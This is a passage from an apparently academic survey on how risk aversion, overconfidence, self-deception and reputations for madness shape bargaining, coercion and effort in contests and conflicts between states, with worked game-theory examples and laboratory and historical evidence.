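Researchers also dispute whether Nash's division has anything to do with fear. The usual theory uses one curve to describe both a person's attitude to risk and how quickly extra gains lose their value. The side that settles for 33 may therefore not be frightened, but simply have less use for anything beyond the first 33. In *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, Volij and Winter (2002) used a theory of choice that separates the two. They found that when both sides were risk-averse, becoming more so had no effect on Nash's division, and when both enjoyed risk, the side that came to enjoy it more got less. These results undermine the idea that being bolder always brings a larger share, although most of the theory still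 uses the single curve.

### Laboratory tests

In *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker (1988) reported three experiments on these predictions. The results supported both the general rule, that risk-averse bargainers do worse, and the exception for risky agreements. However, Murnighan and colleagues thought these effects might be smaller than those found in earlier experiments for focal points, which are outcomes that stand out for some reason other than bargaining strength, as an equal split often does. If so, an obvious division may influence the result more than differences in risk aversion do, at least for the modest sums at stake in laboratory experiments.

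A bargainer who accepts a poor offer may fear the gamble of refusing, or may just be pessimistic about the outcome. A later experiment separated the two explanations by measuring risk aversion and optimism in the same people. Optimism mattered more. Optimists made more aggressive final demands and were significantly more likely to end in a dispute. Risk aversion had no statistically detectable effect on the number of disputes, though there was some evidence that it led to milder demands and lower payoffs.

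*Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* found in an experiment that overconfident people were more likely to fail to agree when there was less to divide. They felt entitled to a larger share whatever the amount. When there was a lot to divide, they started far apart but made concessions until they agreed. They started closer together when there was little, but were reluctant to make concessions.

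*Bargaining with a Residual Claimant* describes an experiment in which one side bore the risk that the prize would turn out larger or smaller than expected. An earlier theory predicted that this side could benefit from bearing the risk, because uncertainty about its future earnings would in effect make it more patient. In the experiment, the risk made it harder to reach agreement. The researchers think the two sides had different ideas of what was fair when only one of them carried the risk.

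### Chicken and commitment

Bargainers can moderate their demands, but in some confrontations the only choice is whether to back down. Game theorists model these confrontations as a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can swerve or keep going. In the table below, the first number in each pair is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
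|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 5, 5 | 0, 10 |
| **A goes straight** | 10, 0 | −40, −40 |

A should go straight if A expects B to swerve, and swerve if A expects B to go straight. If A is unsure and risk-neutral, A should go straight only when the chance that B will swerve is above eight in nine. If A is risk-averse, that chance would need to be higher.

Now suppose that A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. B must choose between 0 and −40, so B swerves and A gets 10. A wins by giving up the ability to swerve, but this works only if B sees the wheel go in time to react and can still steer. If B doesn't see it, A has gained nothing and can no longer swerve to avoid a crash. If both drivers have thrown out their wheels, they will crash.

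Outside the game, such commitments are hard to make. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to bring them into the study of conflict, gave many examples of the difficulty. Binmore and colleagues wrote in their 1989 survey that an opponent can treat a "final offer" as bombast unless the person making it would be better off carrying out the threat. They also describe a model by Vincent Crawford in which a bargainer can back out of a commitment but suffers a loss whose size is uncertain at first. Deadlock can occur, and increasing this loss does not necessarily make it less likely.

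A bold temperament might be more convincing than a threat. A driver who is sure the car would survive a crash unharmed will go straight whatever the other driver does, and doesn't need to remove the steering wheel. Low risk aversion, by contrast, makes a driver readier to go straight only while there is some doubt about what B will do. If B is certain to go straight, there is no gamble, and even a driver with no aversion to risk will swerve and get 0 rather than crash and get −40.

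### When a bold temperament spreads

Suppose that drivers from a large population meet at random, and that the more successful temperaments become more common. A few committed drivers always go straight, and ordinary drivers recognize them and swerve. When two ordinary drivers meet, each goes straight one time in nine, which makes swerving and going straight equally good choices for the other. They get 4.4 on average. Committed drivers get 10 from every ordinary driver they meet, so they multiply. But as they become more common, they crash into each other more often, and their advantage disappears when they reach 12% of the population. Both types then average 3.9, which is less than everyone averaged before committed drivers appeared.

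Committed drivers have no advantage if nobody can recognize them, because ordinary drivers can only respond to how often people go straight overall. As some drivers commit, the ordinary ones swerve more often, which keeps the overall rate of going straight at one in nine, and both types average 4.4. If committed drivers make up more than a ninth of the population, they do worse than ordinary drivers.

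*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves a much more general result. Players may act as though their payoffs differ from their real ones, whether through overconfidence, spite, altruism or something else. In almost every game where players choose from a continuous range of actions, and for almost every such distortion, some amount of it raises a player's real payoff if the other side can see it. Depending on the game, however, a player might gain from the opposite of boldness, such as underrating its prospects or caring about its rival.

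A small distortion affects a player's payoff directly, through the player's own mistakes, and indirectly, through the rival's response. The direct effect is tiny because an accurate player already chooses the best action, and moving slightly away from it makes almost no difference. The indirect effect can be much larger.

In one of their examples, each player chooses a level of activity, *x*, and gets (*α* − *b* × rival's *x* − *x*) × *x*. The players could be two firms deciding how much to produce, where a rival's output lowers the price. An overconfident firm overrates the return on its output and behaves as if *α* were larger than it is. The figures below assume that *α* is 100, *b* is 0.5 and an overconfident firm overrates *α* by 5.

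| | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both accurate | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| First overconfident, and the second knows it | 1,607 | 1,547 |
| First overconfident, and the second does not know | 1,594 | 1,550 |
| Both overconfident, and both know it | 1,554 | 1,554 |

The overconfident firm produces too much, and it gains only because the other firm expects the extra output and cuts back from 40 to 39.3. If the other firm doesn't notice the bias, it keeps producing 40, and overconfidence lowers both firms' profits. When both are overconfident and know it, each earns less than if both were accurate. A player can keep its own preferences and get the same strategic advantage by sending a delegate with distorted ones.

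Heifetz and Segev (2004) applied the idea to negotiation in *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining*. They started from experiments showing that people overvalue what they own and have a self-serving view of what is fair. They suggested that people may become tougher when they bargain face to face. If the opponent can see this toughness and adjusts to it, the tough bargainer may do better. They showed that for an important class of bargaining procedures, the population ends up moderately tough.

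#### When the other side cannot see it

If the rival cannot detect a distortion, the indirect effect disappears. The rival behaves as it would towards anyone else, and the distorted player still suffers from its own mistakes. Ok and Vega-Redondo, and separately Ely and Yilankaya, reached this conclusion in 2001. Ely and Yilankaya showed that when preferences are hidden, evolution can only settle on Nash equilibria of the real game, meaning outcomes where nobody could gain by acting differently while the others stayed the same. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya confirmed this in a more general model in 2007.

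In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder known to refuse low offers will get better ones. But if proposers can't tell which responders are tough, they make everyone the same offer, and tough responders lose money whenever they refuse it. *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) shows that natural selection eliminates toughness when proposers cannot directly observe the commitment to refuse. Toughness can survive in a different game, in which both sides make demands in two stages, but almost the whole prize may be wasted.

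Heifetz and colleagues found that, in an example like that of the two firms, distortions survived even if players saw each other's preferences with some error, or could not see them at all in some encounters. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that even a small chance of seeing the other player's preferences exactly could upset an otherwise stable outcome. But Pardo (2017) showed in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that almost uninformative signals, however often players receive them, do not have this effect on strict equilibria, in which each player has a single best choice. A rival is therefore more likely to be influenced by one clear sign of boldness than by many vague ones.

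Alger and Weibull (2019) concluded in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, a review of the field, that evolution favours people who maximize their own payoffs only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. But great powers and dominant firms are few, and they watch each other for years. Rivals who meet repeatedly may also learn to respond to each other's behaviour without knowing the preferences behind it, so a temperament that is hidden at first can still bring a strategic advantage later. A leader who privately stops being afraid just before a single crisis gets no such advantage unless the other side finds out in time and believes it.

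## Frightening the other side: bluff, self-deception and reputation

A government that isn't afraid of war can tell its rival so, but a frightened government can say the same thing just as easily. The rival therefore has little reason to believe either.

### Believing one's own bluff

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers, in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, argued that people may deceive others better if they have deceived themselves. Liars are usually under stress, and a suspicious listener can look for signs of it in their eyes, voice or sweating palms. People who believe what they say show none of these signs. Natural selection may therefore have favoured minds that keep an unwelcome truth out of consciousness while presenting a better story to others. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, added that self-deception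 spares people the mental effort that lying usually takes.

Trivers applied the idea to fights as well as lies. An animal sizing up a rival should pay close attention to how highly the rival seems to rate itself and how determined it is. An animal that forgot its past defeats would then look more formidable.

Trivers drew on an experiment by Gur and Sackeim, who played recorded voices to people and asked them which were their own. They also measured the electrical response of the skin, which jumps when people hear themselves. Some people denied that a voice was theirs even though their skin had reacted to it, and almost all of them later denied having made any such mistake. People made this mistake more often after the researchers had made them feel bad about themselves. The experiment suggests that the brain can register something that a person sincerely denies, but it does not show that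 the denial fools anyone else.

Trivers's theory also requires an accurate estimate somewhere in the mind. Overconfident competitors in Johnson and Fowler's claiming game have no such estimate and are wrong about their strength. If the hidden estimate can still influence behaviour, a bluffer may back down when the opponent refuses to be frightened. Otherwise the bluffer will go ahead with a fight it is likely to lose.

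### Persuading colleagues and persuading enemies

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested the theory directly in *Deception and Self-Deception*, with 688 people in two experiments. After a difficult mental task, half of the participants learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Everyone then privately estimated how well they had done, and those with a reason to persuade others were more overconfident. The researchers also raised or lowered people's confidence with partly random feedback, and those who became more confident were more persuasive. Greater ability could not explain this result, because some of the difference in confidence was due to chance.

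Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) found something similar outside the laboratory in *Self-Persuasion*, a study of international debating competitions. Debaters came to believe that the facts favoured their own side, even though the organizers had assigned the sides at random. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters had heard the opposing arguments for an hour, and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger. A minister who has to defend a war plan in public may similarly come to believe in it.

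Overconfidence can also raise a person's standing in a group. Anderson and colleagues found that overconfident people had higher status among their peers, in both new and long-standing groups. Ronay, Maddux and von Hippel (2022), who cite this work in *The Cocksure Conundrum*, think this is because overconfident people have the same strong opinions and relaxed manner as capable people, and observers can rarely tell them apart.

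Overconfident people can keep this advantage even after others learn the truth. In three studies published as *When Overconfidence Is Revealed to Others*, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found no backlash, and group members still thought well of people whose overconfidence had been exposed. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney and colleagues (2019) found that the reaction depended on how people had expressed their confidence. After their real performance came out, those who had put their confidence into words were judged more harshly than cautious people, while those who had shown it only in their manner kept their advantage, perhaps because they had made no claim that anyone could hold against them.

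An enemy has more reason than a colleague to expose an overconfident person, because an enemy who calls a bluff may win the prize, while a colleague gains little. Ronay and colleagues describe an animal example in male fig wasps, some of which grow jaws 50% larger than expected for their body size. These males get into fewer fights than typical males and mate more often. But they do badly and suffer more injuries when forced to fight, so their display benefits them only because other males seldom test it.

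### Why weaker armies fight

Before a battle, both armies often believe they can win. Some weak armies must fight, because the enemy has cornered them, their commanders are sacrificing them for a larger plan or politicians have demanded action. But clearly weaker armies also fight when they have peaceful alternatives. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham (1999), in *Is military incompetence adaptive?*, suggested two ways such overconfidence could help an army win. It might strengthen the army's resolve and make it fight better, which he called performance enhancement. Or it might make the army look stronger than it is and frighten the enemy, which he called opponent deception.

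Wrangham distinguished between battles, in which both sides can assess each other beforehand, and raids, in which only the attacker can. Stronger resolve would be useful in both, but a bluff is useless in a raid because the victims don't know that anyone is coming. Attackers should therefore be overconfident in both raids and battles if overconfidence exists to improve performance, but only in battles if it exists to deceive opponents.

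Johnson, Wrangham and Rosen (2002) tested these predictions in a second paper, *Is military incompetence adaptive?* They used data that the US Historical Evaluation Research Organisation had collected on engagements, mainly in the Second World War and the Arab-Israeli wars. They treated extreme risk-taking as a sign of positive illusions and compared battles and surprise attacks. The results supported opponent deception over performance enhancement, but did not rule out other explanations.

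Planning could make surprise attacks less risky than battles even if nobody ever bluffed. In a surprise attack, the attacker can choose the time and place, wait for good intelligence and call off the operation if the odds get worse. And risk-taking may reflect low risk aversion rather than overconfidence.

The data also have a selection effect. When a bluff succeeds completely, the enemy withdraws, so the data include only battles in which neither side frightened the other away. Greater risk-taking in these battles is consistent with armies bluffing, but we can't infer from it how often bluffing works or whether confidence makes soldiers fight better.

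### The madman theory

Bluffing is especially hard with nuclear weapons, because carrying out the threat could destroy the country that made it. In a 1959 lecture, "The Political Uses of Madness", the American strategist Daniel Ellsberg argued that a leader could make such a threat believable by seeming mad. Thomas Schelling made a similar argument. Richard Nixon later called his own version the "madman theory", as Roseanne McManus (2019) recounts in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*. Nixon reportedly wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he "might do anything to stop the war".

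Ellsberg has said he meant the lecture as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice to American presidents. Nixon's attempts to seem mad won no concessions, according to a commentary published by Tufts University. McManus also cites research by Sechser and Fuhrmann, who found that Nixon, Khrushchev and North Korea's leaders failed to convince opponents that they were mad enough to carry out their nuclear threats.

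Ellsberg described two ways a leader could seem mad. The leader might be unpredictable, so that rivals could not rule out any action, or might be consistent and rational but have unusual goals or expectations. Overconfidence and low risk aversion both fit the second description.

A threat can work even if it is unlikely to be carried out, as long as the threatened disaster is large enough. Suppose a state would lose 10 by giving way and 1,000 in a war. If refusing carries a 3% chance of war and giving way carries none, the state would lose 30 on average by refusing, so it should give way. Any chance of war above 1% would be enough.

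However, a threat must also come with a promise not to carry it out if the other side gives way. Schelling pointed out that "one more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. If the threatening leader is so unstable that there would be a 2.5% chance of war even after a concession, the threatened state loses 35 on average by giving way and should refuse. It should also refuse if it expects three more demands of the same size, since it would lose 40 by giving way to all four, unless it hopes to be in a better position to fight later.

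#### Four reputations

This need for reassurance led McManus to distinguish between kinds of perceived madness. Opponents may think that a leader weighs the consequences but has extreme preferences, or that the leader sometimes doesn't weigh them. They may also see the madness as limited to certain issues or provocations, or as part of the leader's whole character. She argued that limited madness can help a leader, particularly one who still seems to weigh the consequences, while general madness does harm. She illustrated the argument with four cases.

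| Leader | How opponents saw the leader | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Hitler, over the Sudetenland in 1938 | Calculating, with extreme aims on uniting Germans | Gave way |
| Khrushchev, over Berlin | Usually rational, but might lash out if challenged | Stood firm |
| Saddam Hussein, against George W. Bush | Calculating, but extreme on every issue | Invaded |
| Qaddafi, against Reagan | Might lash out at any time | Bombed Libya |

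Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, called Hitler "half mad" shortly before the Sudetenland crisis. After meeting him, Chamberlain told the cabinet that Hitler had shown no signs of insanity. British officials thought Hitler's threat of war was real, but they believed, or at least hoped, that he would be satisfied once he had the Sudetenland. In the Berlin crisis, Khrushchev's opponents thought he might start a war in anger, but they were determined enough to take that risk.

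American officials saw no point in reassuring Saddam Hussein or Qaddafi. They thought Saddam would eventually start another conflict, which made it more attractive to remove him before he grew stronger. They thought Qaddafi could not be influenced. In 1986, after the bombing of a disco in Berlin, American aircraft attacked targets including the barracks where Qaddafi lived. The White House had prepared a statement in case he was killed.

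These cases make the argument plausible, but there is only one for each type, and Germany and the Soviet Union were far more dangerous enemies than Iraq or Libya. The United States may have attacked Saddam and Qaddafi simply because it could. McManus replies that fear of Saddam's future strength was a reason to attack early. This is a fair point about Iraq, but the four leaders still differed in power.

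### What happened to leaders with mad reputations

McManus also tested the theory on a much larger sample. To measure reputations, researchers searched major English-language newspapers from 1986 to 2010 for words such as "crazy", "insane" and "irrational" near "leader", "president" or "prime minister", and checked that each result referred to a current leader. According to the online appendix to *Crazy Like a Fox?*, McManus then adjusted the counts for how much coverage a typical leader of that country would receive, so that American presidents would not score higher merely because newspapers write about them more.

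*Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus 2020) tested whether a reputation for madness deters challenges, using 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders. A challenge meant threatening, displaying or using force. In the corrected results, a reputation for madness made a leader more likely to be challenged. Leaders with a slight reputation were challenged about 1.4 times as often as those with none, and the effect of a strong reputation was much larger. The comparison took account of military strength and of how many disputes each leader had recently started.

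The result for strong reputations held up when McManus left out quotations, counted only newspapers from outside the United States, or excluded English-speaking Western countries. Of the 20 most influential observations, 12 involve Saddam Hussein, although none is influential enough to be a concern by itself. A greater problem is that leaders partly earn a reputation for madness. Those who had recently started more disputes were more likely to have one, and journalists may also have noticed dangerous behaviour that the statistics didn't measure. The study is therefore better evidence that such a reputation fails to keep challengers away than that it attracts them.

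To study coercion, McManus examined whether targets responded with threats or force of their own in 759 disputes that had already begun. Targets did so about 42% of the time, and were more likely to resist a challenger with a strong reputation for madness. But only about 14 of the disputes had such a challenger, and the effect disappeared when McManus averaged reputations over five or ten years.

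Targets were less likely to resist a challenger with a slight reputation, as long as the challenger had less than about 40% of the two states' combined military capabilities. The original article had found this benefit among strong states, but after McManus corrected an error in the data on military strength, it appeared among weak states instead. Even in the corrected results, the evidence that the benefit depends on strength is only borderline statistically significant.

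In the same data, leaders with strong reputations for madness were less likely than others to answer a challenge with threats or force. Their reputation was therefore a poor guide to how they would respond, so a challenger who realized this had less to fear.

### Audiences at home and open bluffing

Experiments on individuals have produced more favourable results. McManus cites studies in which negotiators won concessions by showing anger or changing their emotions unpredictably. But a negotiator in an experiment can usually concede without worrying that it will weaken them in the next crisis, so these results may exaggerate what a government could achieve.

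In *Madman or Mad Genius?*, Schwartz (2023) used five survey experiments to separate the effects of a leader's perceived madness abroad from its effects at home. Perceived madness gave leaders a limited advantage over foreign adversaries, but it also hurt them significantly at home, which could reduce or cancel that advantage. A foreign government may take a threat less seriously if it expects the leader's own public or legislature to resist. All four leaders in McManus's case studies were dictators, who had less to fear from voters.

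Donald Trump's second term has revived the debate. Talmadge and Seitz (2025), in *Why Trump’s madman act doesn’t work*, compare the madman to a drunk driver in a game of chicken. The drunk may have the smaller car, and so more to lose from a crash, but can still make the other driver swerve by failing to grasp the danger. They argue that leaders who have tried this have mostly failed. They also quote the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who described the administration's changing tariff threats as "strategic uncertainty".

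A leader who advertises unpredictability as a strategy gives the other side a reason to think the madness is an act, which is why McManus had already advised Trump to stop praising the madman theory in public. Sincere belief would solve this problem, as in Trivers's account of self-deception, but a leader who really believes that a war would be easy may start it after a failed threat, when a bluffer could still back down.

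Trump's policy toward Iran is another example of the madman strategy. The Washington Examiner's *Trump walks a fine line between madness and the madman theory* (2026) notes that Nixon used the strategy selectively and in secret, while Trump uses it openly and regularly. The article describes repeated claims that peace was near, each followed by more military action. If Iranian leaders conclude that agreement won't stop the attacks, they will have less reason to make concessions, however much they fear the next attack. So far, this is an argument about a single conflict and not a test of the theory.

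### When fear leads to resistance

A display of fearlessness is most likely to work when the other side would lose little by giving way and expects to be left alone afterwards. This may be why a slight reputation for madness seemed to help weak states in McManus's data. A weak state with an erratic leader can be dangerous enough to be worth satisfying, but it is unlikely to come back and take everything else.

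A powerful state has more trouble reassuring its opponent that it won't attack once its demand is met. In a model by Kydd and McManus, as McManus describes it, a state can attack even after the opponent concedes. Reducing that state's cost of war made its threats more believable, but could also make peaceful coercion harder, because the opponent feared that a concession would leave it weaker in a later conflict. Low risk aversion could have the same effect here, because an opponent that expects its rival to keep taking risks has little to gain by giving in to the first demand.

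Other states may not care about the territory in dispute, but they will care if the bold state looks likely to threaten them next. Boldness can therefore produce the defensive alliances that were missing from the simulation of warring states.

Hitler's demands in 1938 and 1939 show how quickly this can happen. He could present the Sudetenland as a limited claim because most of its people were German. In March 1939 he occupied Prague and the surrounding Czech lands, where most people were Czech. His threats were now at least as believable as the year before, but his promises had lost their credibility. Britain and France guaranteed Poland's independence within weeks, and declared war when Germany invaded it in September.

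## Effort and performance once the contest has begun

If neither rival gives way, the outcome depends on how much effort each makes and how well it performs. Wrangham suggested that overconfidence could still help by strengthening an army's resolve, but the comparison of battles with surprise attacks gave that idea little support. Economists have modelled effort in contests, and psychologists have tested whether confident people perform better.

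### Complacency and encouragement

In the standard model, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, each side decides how much effort to spend and cannot recover it, whether it wins or loses. Its chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so a side that spends 30 units against a rival's 20 wins 60% of the time.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 units of effort. Two risk-neutral rivals with accurate beliefs will each put in 25 units, win half the time and gain 25 on average after subtracting their effort. Neither has a reason to put in more, because a 26th unit would raise its chance of winning by slightly less than one percentage point, which is worth slightly less than the extra unit of effort.

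In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) treat an overconfident side as one that overrates the effect of its own effort. The table below uses their formula to compare a side that judges this effect accurately with one that thinks it is twice as large as it is, holding the rival's effort fixed.

| Rival spends | Side | Effort | True chance of winning | Average gain after costs |
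|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accurate | 17.4 | 78% | 60.28 |
| 5 | Overconfident | 13.3 | 73% | 59.38 |
| 25 | Accurate | 25.0 | 50% | 25.00 |
| 25 | Overconfident | 22.9 | 48% | 24.90 |
| 60 | Accurate | 17.5 | 23% | 5.08 |
| 60 | Overconfident | 24.8 | 29% | 4.45 |

Against a rival that puts in 25 units of effort, the overconfident side becomes complacent. It thinks that matching those 25 units would give it a 67% chance of winning, and that the last unit would add only 0.9 percentage points, so it cuts back to about 23. Against a rival that puts in 60 units, the same bias makes it try harder. An accurate side stops at 17.5 units, where its chance of winning is 23%. The overconfident side thinks its chance at that point is 37% and that another unit would add 1.3 points, so it continues to 24.8.

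Effort makes the most difference when a contest is close. An overconfident side that is losing thinks the contest is closer than it is, and one in an even contest thinks it is ahead. In this example, the overconfident side spends more than a side with accurate beliefs only if the rival spends more than about 34.

The extra effort against the stronger rival raises the share of victories from 23% to 29%. Overconfidence therefore helps here if winning means taking the prize, but in all three cases it slightly reduces what a contestant gains after subtracting the effort spent.

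A rival would spend 60 only if it valued the prize more than the first side did, at about 340, as a country might when it is defending its own territory. If such a rival knew about the overconfidence, it would respond to the extra effort by raising its own to 67. The overconfident side's chance of winning would then fall to 27%, and its average gain to 2.3. A rival that is well ahead and determined to stay there thus increases its effort when it notices overconfidence, unlike the rival in the earlier example of two firms, which cut back.

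### Overrating strength and underrating cost

Theorists disagree about whether overconfidence raises effort, mainly because they model overconfidence differently. Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst (2011), in *Overconfidence can improve an agent's relative and absolute performance in contests*, assumed that an overconfident player underestimates its cost of effort. They found that a moderate bias could improve the player's performance relative to an accurate opponent, and could even bring an absolute advantage. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, assumed instead that the player overrates its ability. In their evenly matched two-player contest, overconfidence in either player lowers both players' efforts.

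The next table compares the two mistakes. The rivals are equally strong, the prize is again worth 100, and the accurate side knows about the other's bias and responds to it.

| The biased side's mistake | Its effort | Its chance of winning | Its average gain | Rival's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 50% | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Thinks its effort counts double | 22.8 | 48% | 25.0 | 27.3 |
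| Thinks effort costs 20% less than it does | 30.9 | 56% | 24.7 | 19.8 |

Overrating one's strength and underrating the cost both have little effect on the biased side's own gain, but they have opposite effects on its rival. A side that overrates its strength makes less effort, which benefits the rival. A side that underrates the cost makes more effort and does better than its rival, though it earns slightly less than it would have with accurate beliefs. Underrating the cost would therefore be an advantage if the two sides were competing to outgrow each other.

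A side that underrates its cost of effort can also gain in absolute terms if it was already the stronger one. Suppose effort costs it half as much as it costs its rival. If it knows this, it gains 44.4 on average. If it thinks its cost is 40% of the rival's, it puts in more effort, the rival cuts back because some of its own effort now seems hopeless, and the average gain rises to 45.9.

Santos-Pinto and Sekeris object that overconfident people rarely underestimate how burdensome effort is. They argue that political leaders and managers usually understand the stakes and the effort required but overestimate their own chances of winning. Their view is doubtful for war, since leaders can be right that they will win and still badly underestimate the cost, as the United States did in Iraq. A government could easily make both mistakes, and their effects on its effort would partly cancel out.

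The effect of overconfidence on effort also depends on the kind of contest. In Tullock's model, the chance of winning depends on the ratio between the two sides' efforts. In economists' model of a tournament, each side's result is its ability multiplied by its effort, plus some luck, and the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two results. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris find that a moderately overconfident player in a tournament can work harder than an equally able, accurate rival and win more often, because a small bias makes effort look more productive without making victory look safe. A very overconfident player thinks it is far enough ahead to relax, and it loses more often than it wins. It is not clear which kind of contest a real war is, so these models cannot settle whether an overconfident army will try harder.

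#### After an early victory

Confidence may also change during a conflict. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2026), in *Success, Learning, and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests*, model a newcomer who is unsure of his ability and overestimates the chance that it is high. Winning the first round increases his bias if his ability was unlikely to be high, and reduces it otherwise.

An early win misleads a weak side more than a strong one. Suppose that a very able player wins the first round 80% of the time and a less able one 40% of the time. A newcomer has a 10% chance of being very able but thinks the chance is 20%. If he wins, the correct figure rises to 18% and his own estimate to 33%, so his error grows from 10 points to 15. If the correct figure had started at 80% and his estimate at 90%, a win would have raised them to 89% and 95%, and the error would have shrunk to 6 points. In the model,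 overconfidence can raise the newcomer's effort in both rounds and make him more likely to win the contest, which may help explain why overconfident people often rise to the top of organizations.

#### More than two rivals

When many rivals compete for a prize, each has a small chance of winning, and overconfidence is more likely to encourage effort than complacency. Five accurate rivals competing for a prize of 100 would each spend 16 and gain 4 on average. If all five think their own effort counts about one and a half times as much as it does, they each spend 20 and gain nothing. If they think it counts double, they spend 111 between them, and each loses about 2 on average.

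An accurate rival would do well to stay out of this last contest, since its first unit of effort would give it less than a 1% chance of winning. Overconfident competitors would then win every time, as in the simulation of warring states, but here they would lose money. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris also find that when entry is optional, overconfidence always increases the number of players who enter. But if the overconfident players are less able than their accurate rivals and mistakenly think they are equally able, they put in less effort than those rivals and are less likely to win.

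#### Overconfidence among allies

Each side in a conflict is usually a group, and effort works differently among partners than between rivals. Ludwig, Wichardt and Wickhorst (2011), in *On the Positive Effects of Overconfident Self-Perception in Teams*, consider two partners whose efforts reinforce each other, so each has more reason to work when the other does. An overconfident partner works too hard. If the other partner knows this, they also work harder, and the overconfident partner can end up better off, provided the bias is small or the efforts reinforce each other strongly. If the other partner doesn't know, the overconfident partner gains nothing in return for the extra work.

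Two allied armies might benefit in this way if each knew that the other would press its attack. The model describes how a team divides work and includes no enemy, so it does not show whether the alliance would win. The researchers also note that overconfidence would have no effect on people who knew they were overconfident, because they would correct for it.

### Fear of loss and effort

Caution can either reduce or increase a side's effort in a contest, because spending more increases what the side loses if it is defeated but also makes defeat less likely. Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, found no general answer to whether the more risk-averse side has the better or the worse chance of winning. Konrad and Schlesinger (1997) reached a similar conclusion about effort.

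The balance between the two effects depends partly on whether a side is ahead. The table compares a risk-neutral side with a risk-averse side that starts with 100 of its own wealth and values its final wealth at its square root. Both sides judge the odds correctly.

| Rival spends | Risk-neutral side spends | Risk-averse side spends |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| 25 | 25.0 | 23.8 |
| 60 | 17.5 | 11.7 |

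A risk-averse side that is well ahead spends slightly more than a risk-neutral one to guard against an upset. If it is far behind, it saves its resources, and its chance of winning drops from 23% to 16%. Like overconfidence, low risk aversion therefore makes a side try harder when it is losing and relax when it is comfortably ahead.

For evenly matched rivals, the effect of risk aversion on effort also depends on a trait economists call prudence. A prudent person responds to an uncertain future by keeping more in reserve. Treich, in *Risk-Aversion and Prudence in Rent-Seeking Games*, proved that when there are two players, risk aversion lowers their effort below the risk-neutral level if and only if they are prudent. The side in the table is prudent, so it spends 23.8 instead of 25 against an equal. Menegatti (2020), in *Risk aversion in two-period rent-seeking games*, found that more risk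 aversion reduces effort even without prudence when the players pay for their effort in one period and the prize arrives in the next. Military spending often has this form, since a government pays for ships and aircraft years before it knows whether it will use them.

Cautious sides can also fight harder than bold ones. Skaperdas and Gan found that the more risk-averse side always has the better chance of winning under limited liability, where a loser's losses are capped. For example, a firm that borrows all the money it spends on a patent race can default if it fails, so its spending matters to it only if it wins and must repay the loan out of the prize. If a rival spends 25 on a prize of 100, a risk-neutral firm with such a loan spends 31 and wins 55% of the time. A risk-averse firm that values money at its square root spends 43 and wins 63% of the time, because it will give up part of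 the prize for a better chance of getting any of it.

Meyer and Saving, in *Risk and Risk Aversion Effects in Contests with Contingent Payments*, found that the usual effect of risk aversion reverses in contests where only the winner pays. A government pays this way when it offers allies a share of the territory it hopes to conquer. The same reasoning could apply to a ruler who expects to be killed after a defeat and so has no use for anything left in the treasury. Such a ruler may fight desperately out of fear, so an enemy would be wrong to mistake that fear for weakness.

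If the two sides divide the prize in proportion to their efforts, there is no gamble, and Skaperdas and Gan found that risk aversion makes no difference.

### Contests in the laboratory

In experiments, people spend 72% more on contests than the standard model predicts, according to a review cited by Lien, Zhao and Zheng in *Perception Bias in Tullock Contests*. In the example with a prize of 100, each of two rivals would spend 43 instead of 25, and together they would use up most of the prize.

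Overconfidence is unlikely to explain overspending in two-player contests. According to Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, believing that one's effort counts for more than it does can explain overspending only when there are more than two players. Overspending is also hard to explain by risk attitudes alone. Schmidt, Shupp and Walker had the same people take part in three contests in which they should behave the same way if everyone is risk-neutral, but usually not otherwise. No mixture of risk preferences could account for what people did if they were all choosing their best response to one another. A model that combined different risk preferences with mistakes, which people make less often when they would lose more, came much closer to matching their behaviour.

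Millner and Pratt ran an experiment whose results were consistent with the expectation that risk-averse people spend less. But contestants in these experiments spend too much on average, so someone who spends less than they do will often keep more money. A bolder player in the same position might win more prizes and still end up with less money.

### Confidence in simulated crises

Contests over money leave out much of what happens in an international crisis. In 2006, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues published a wargame study in which people played the leaders of rival countries in a dispute. The players first predicted their rank among all 200 participants, with 1 as the best. An unbiased group would predict an average rank of about 100. The 186 people with complete records predicted an average of 72, so they were overconfident as a group. This overconfidence appeared among the men but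 not the women.

Players who attacked had been more confident than those who did not, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Players who expected to rank highest did slightly worse than others (the correlation between expected and actual rank was −0.16), but even this weak link disappears if one uses scores instead of ranks. Confidence therefore probably had little to do with success in either direction.

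In a follow-up, *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) tested whether the same was true of more realistic decisions. They asked 130 men at a Californian university to imagine being the US president during three crises: a hijacked airliner, a resurgence of the Taliban in Afghanistan and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. In each crisis, the men could make concessions, negotiate or use force, and they rated their choice's chance of success from 0 to 10.

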